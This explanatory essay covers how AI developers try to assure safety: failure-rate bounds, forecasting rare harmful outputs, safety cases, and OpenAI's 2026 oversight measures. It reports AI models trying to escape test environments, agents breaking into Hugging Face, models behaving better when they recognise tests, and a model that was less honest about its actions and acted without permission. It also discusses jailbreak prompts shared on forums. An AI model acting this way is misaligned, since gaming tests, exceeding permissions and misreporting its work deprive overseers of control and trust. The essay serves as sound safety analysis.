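Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 3 prompts in 10,000. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, that bound allows about 300,000 failures a day. The model may fail far less often, but 10,000 prompts are too few to show it.

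The developer would need 3 billion answers without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day. A heavily used model produces that many in three days, whereas a taxi fleet needs years to drive enough miles. Checking the answers is the hard part, because people usually notice a crash, but a wrong drug dose looks much like a right one. Checking 3 billion answers at 30 seconds each would occupy 12,500 people for a year. A second AI model could do the checking, but if it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise 3 million false alarms. If it misses half of the real failures, the upper bound doubles.

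### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to learn more from a small test. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times. For one exact answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. An ordinary test records a pass both for a prompt with a one in a thousand chance of a harmful answer and for a prompt with a one in a billion chance.

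The researchers then look only at the worst prompts. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that just one prompt in n reaches. They assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are positive constants. To find them, they give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records.

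For example, suppose (with invented figures) that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and according to the formula it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt |
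|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly miss the harmful answer. But a billion prompts would probably include one that produces it about once in 12 tries.

Small risks also add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. In the experiments, this combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was very likely to produce a harmful answer.

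Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each written by an AI model. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The typical errors below are converted from the average errors on a logarithmic scale.

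| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error of a factor of 50. The method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction to err. It underestimated the worst prompt's elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, but those underestimates would still have given false reassurance.

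Most of these figures concern one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a certain keyword. The forecasts were then typically off by a factor of only 1.5. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but it is not good enough to approve a release.

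Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, along with 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer needs a forecast when no system prompt in the sample has made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller.

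Engineers who test cars sometimes count a common event that precedes a rare crash, but they have to know how often that event leads to a crash. An elicitation probability avoids that problem because it measures the failure itself. But the method has been checked only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and the most dangerous prompt in a billion may be of a kind that the sample didn't contain. Testers also have to choose the harmful behaviour before they start, so the method can forecast that behaviour on prompts nobody has thought of but can't forecast unforeseen types of failure.

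### Units, benchmarks and determined users

Any failure rate for general-purpose AI also needs a unit of exposure, such as a test run or an action. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its isolated test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If each run involved 200 actions (an invented figure), that would be about one attempt per 13,000 actions. A business can't use either rate to predict how many attempts to expect in a year, because its tasks will differ from the test.

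General-purpose AI also lacks an agreed human benchmark. Police record crashes, but nobody keeps national statistics on how often lawyers or programmers give wrong answers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those as safe. Researchers could first measure the human error rate for some jobs, but there is no equivalent rate for a model that does thousands of jobs, some of which no person has ever done at that scale.

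AI models also face users who search for prompts that make them misbehave, whereas roads don't change in response to a car's weaknesses. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals. At a billion prompts a day, that is about one failure a day. If the person who finds the prompt posts it on a forum and 50,000 people use it the next day, there will be about 50,000 failures that day, even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries adapt in this way and that their forecasts don't allow for it.

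A single rate also doesn't show how severe the failures are. If 300,000 failures a day are mostly bad recipes and wrong film dates, they matter less than one successful attack on a hospital's computers. A developer can calculate a separate rate for each level of harm, but the most serious level will have the fewest cases, so its rate will be the most uncertain.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that its engineers had programmed to recognise emissions tests and clean the exhaust properly only during them. A language model can also learn to tell tests from real use, even if nobody intends it to, because test scenarios often look artificial.

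In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a training method that cut covert misbehaviour in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. But they found that awareness of being tested made the models behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

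Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 test prompts are evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 300,000 failures a day to 3 million. The developer doesn't know what proportion of tests the model really recognises, because a model may notice a test without saying so in its reasoning.

In late 2026, developers still had no settled way to assure the safety of general-purpose AI. In its September training guidelines, OpenAI called on developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested and to set limits beyond which work stops, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, warned that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release,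 Asianet Newsable reports.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from past use, which Jones and colleagues also recommend so that the sample resembles real demand. This works fairly well for questions but is harder for agents, because the test must include a convincing copy of the bank or company network that the agent could damage.

### Arguing from inability, safeguards or trustworthiness

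If no test can establish a low enough failure rate, the developer needs an argument that explains why the model should be safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four categories, three of which apply to current models.

| Argument | Claim about attacks on hospital networks | Typical evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't carry one out, even with an expert's help | It fails at easier versions of the task | Better tools, further training or a stronger model |
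| Safeguards (Clymer's "control") | The model could, but the measures around it would stop the attack | Specialists try to defeat the measures and fail | Real attackers are more capable or more patient |
| Trustworthiness | The model could, but it wouldn't | Good behaviour in many tests, and records of how it was trained | The model recognises the tests |

The fourth category, deference, is for models so advanced that people can no longer judge them and have to rely on another AI system's advice. The developer would then need a reason to trust that system.

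In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply safety cases to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it. They take "safe enough" to mean that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They also include arguments from inability, alongside arguments that estimate the risk directly.

The inability argument is the most attractive of these for hazards that nobody can list. Someone still has to name the harm, such as breaking into a network, but if the model can't do it, the developer doesn't have to know which prompt, tool or chain of events might lead it to try.

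The drawback is that the argument holds only until models improve. Suppose a certain attack would take an expert 40 hours, the best model can manage tasks of 5 hours, and that length doubles every four months. The margin would be gone in a year. Customers could reduce it sooner by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. Tests also show only that the testers failed to get the model to do something. If a model recognised the test and held back, it would look less capable than it is, so an argument from inability depends partly on the model's trustworthiness.

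OpenAI can probably no longer argue that its models are safe because they are unable to carry out serious computer attacks, since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. In effect, it was trying to replace the argument from inability with evidence that its models are trustworthy and its safeguards are effective.

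Independence is a problem for AI safeguards too, because a single weakness could defeat several of them at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection intended to back each other up. The approach relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when the model's behaviour is less certain, and more on the model's own good behaviour as more people get access to it. That order is sensible, but it makes the safety argument depend most on the model's trustworthiness when the public is using it.

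When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. It said a safety case should still, ideally, bound the probability of a catastrophe. But nobody can calculate that bound from a record that contains no catastrophes, so much of it would have to come from expert judgment, like the assessor's 90% in conservative Bayesian inference.

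### What safety engineers would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the method. All three work at the University of York, long a centre of research on safety cases. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. Clymer and colleagues, for example, say they focus on deployment decisions. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many steps in the safety argument. A developer who only tests a finished model has skipped most of those steps, even if the tests find nothing wrong.

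The July attack supports this criticism. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so a safety case for release would not have covered it. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around rules. A safety case that began with training might have revealed this.

Feakins and colleagues also find weak steps in published examples. In one, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between to explain why the evidence is sufficient. They would import several tools from safety engineering:

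| Tool | What it does | Possible use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Tracks each hazard and the actions taken on it | Agents' unexpected messages stay on the list until someone deals with them |
| Risk owner | Names who accepts the residual risk | One executive answers for a decision to resume testing |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Requires further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | The developer has to explain why it rejected an extra safeguard |
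| Safety integrity levels | Set stricter requirements for functions that reduce greater risks | A monitor that guards against a catastrophe must meet a higher standard |
| Through-life argument | Covers the system from design until it is retired | Choices of training data and later updates become part of the case |

The hazard log and the risk owner are the easiest to adopt and perhaps the most useful. Different staff at OpenAI dealt with several warnings between May and early July 2026. If those warnings had all been open entries in one log, the person who approved the return to testing on 7 July would have had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They might have made the same decision, but they would have been more likely to notice the pattern.

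ALARP is less helpful for the worst risks. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage. It saves $1 million on average, so a risk owner could reasonably call the cost grossly disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues note that human extinction might count as an infinite harm, which would make even a tiny chance of it infinitely bad, and they offer ALARP as a way to avoid this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, including never building the model. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on the risk before applying ALARP.

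Integrity levels may also be too lenient at this scale. A function that fails once in 10,000 demands would satisfy a strict level in industrial machinery, but it would fail 100,000 times a day if it handled a billion prompts daily. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels and that many quantitative methods may not work for AI.

In their own example, the safety case is that a model will not have a catastrophic impact because its developer has controlled two hazardous events: the model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the model only pretending to share its developer's aims. The argument has a branch for each event, covering development, release and the period afterwards. This is more complete than a set of release tests, but it still depends on a list of hazards, and neither branch would cover a third. Monitoring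 the model throughout its life gives the developer a chance to add a missing hazard later, unless that hazard causes a catastrophe the first time it appears.

### OpenAI's proposal and the model it did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The proposed requirement is weaker than the title suggests, because the documents need not be full safety cases. OpenAI would like them to be, but calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

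Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, a role similar to that of the York researchers' risk owner. The veto gives real power to reviewers who have doubts, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model.

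The guidelines also ask for written dissents and a complete account of the residual risks, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. thezvi welcomes them but worries about relying on enumeration, and would not consider the full set an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A signature can confirm that the developer has considered every listed risk, but not that the list is complete.

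The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the models. Feakins and colleagues had criticised other researchers for the opposite omission. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October after a pause and now requires an approved safety justification for every agent task in its research systems, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

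OpenAI also announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes the interview and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

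OpenAI could make this decision by running both models through the same tests, without a human benchmark or an absolute failure rate. If a model behaves badly in such tests even though it may know it is being tested, there is little reason to expect better behaviour in real use, unless the test scenarios are unusually provocative. A pass is weaker evidence, since the model may have passed because it recognised the test. Developers can therefore rely on these tests more confidently to stop a release than to approve one.

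### Who checks the claims

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI audits, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The commentary argues that audits and the other remedies discussed that month address companies' procedures rather than the engineering failures behind the July attack. This is a real danger, because an auditor can confirm that three executives signed a safety case without finding out whether its claims are true.

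On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), and a company that signs it can still decide how much its auditor can see.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for the first phase of a programme that embeds outside assessors in the company, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the accord. It chose four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is the closest to a test of a safety case. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that a team of six will examine over four months:

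- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

The first three claims support an argument from trustworthiness, and the last supports one from safeguards. The first also covers a subject that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out of their August investigation. Each claim could be false, and Apollo will be able to check it against training data, unreleased models and monitoring records. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on the same subject before, which gives it useful knowledge but makes it less of an outsider.

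Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

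In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo is contacted by an employee who isn't on an approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

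The restriction on conversations matters most for hazards missing from the safety case. Apollo can test the safety case's four claims with data and models. But to learn of a fifth claim that OpenAI should have included, Apollo would probably need to hear from an engineer who had noticed something odd, and that engineer may hesitate to speak if OpenAI has to be told about the conversation.

Common standards would give assessors a firmer basis for judging safety cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this.

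OpenAI suggests setting those levels by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to mistake for a measure of good behaviour, but it doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this and says that scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because it calculated them with internal code.
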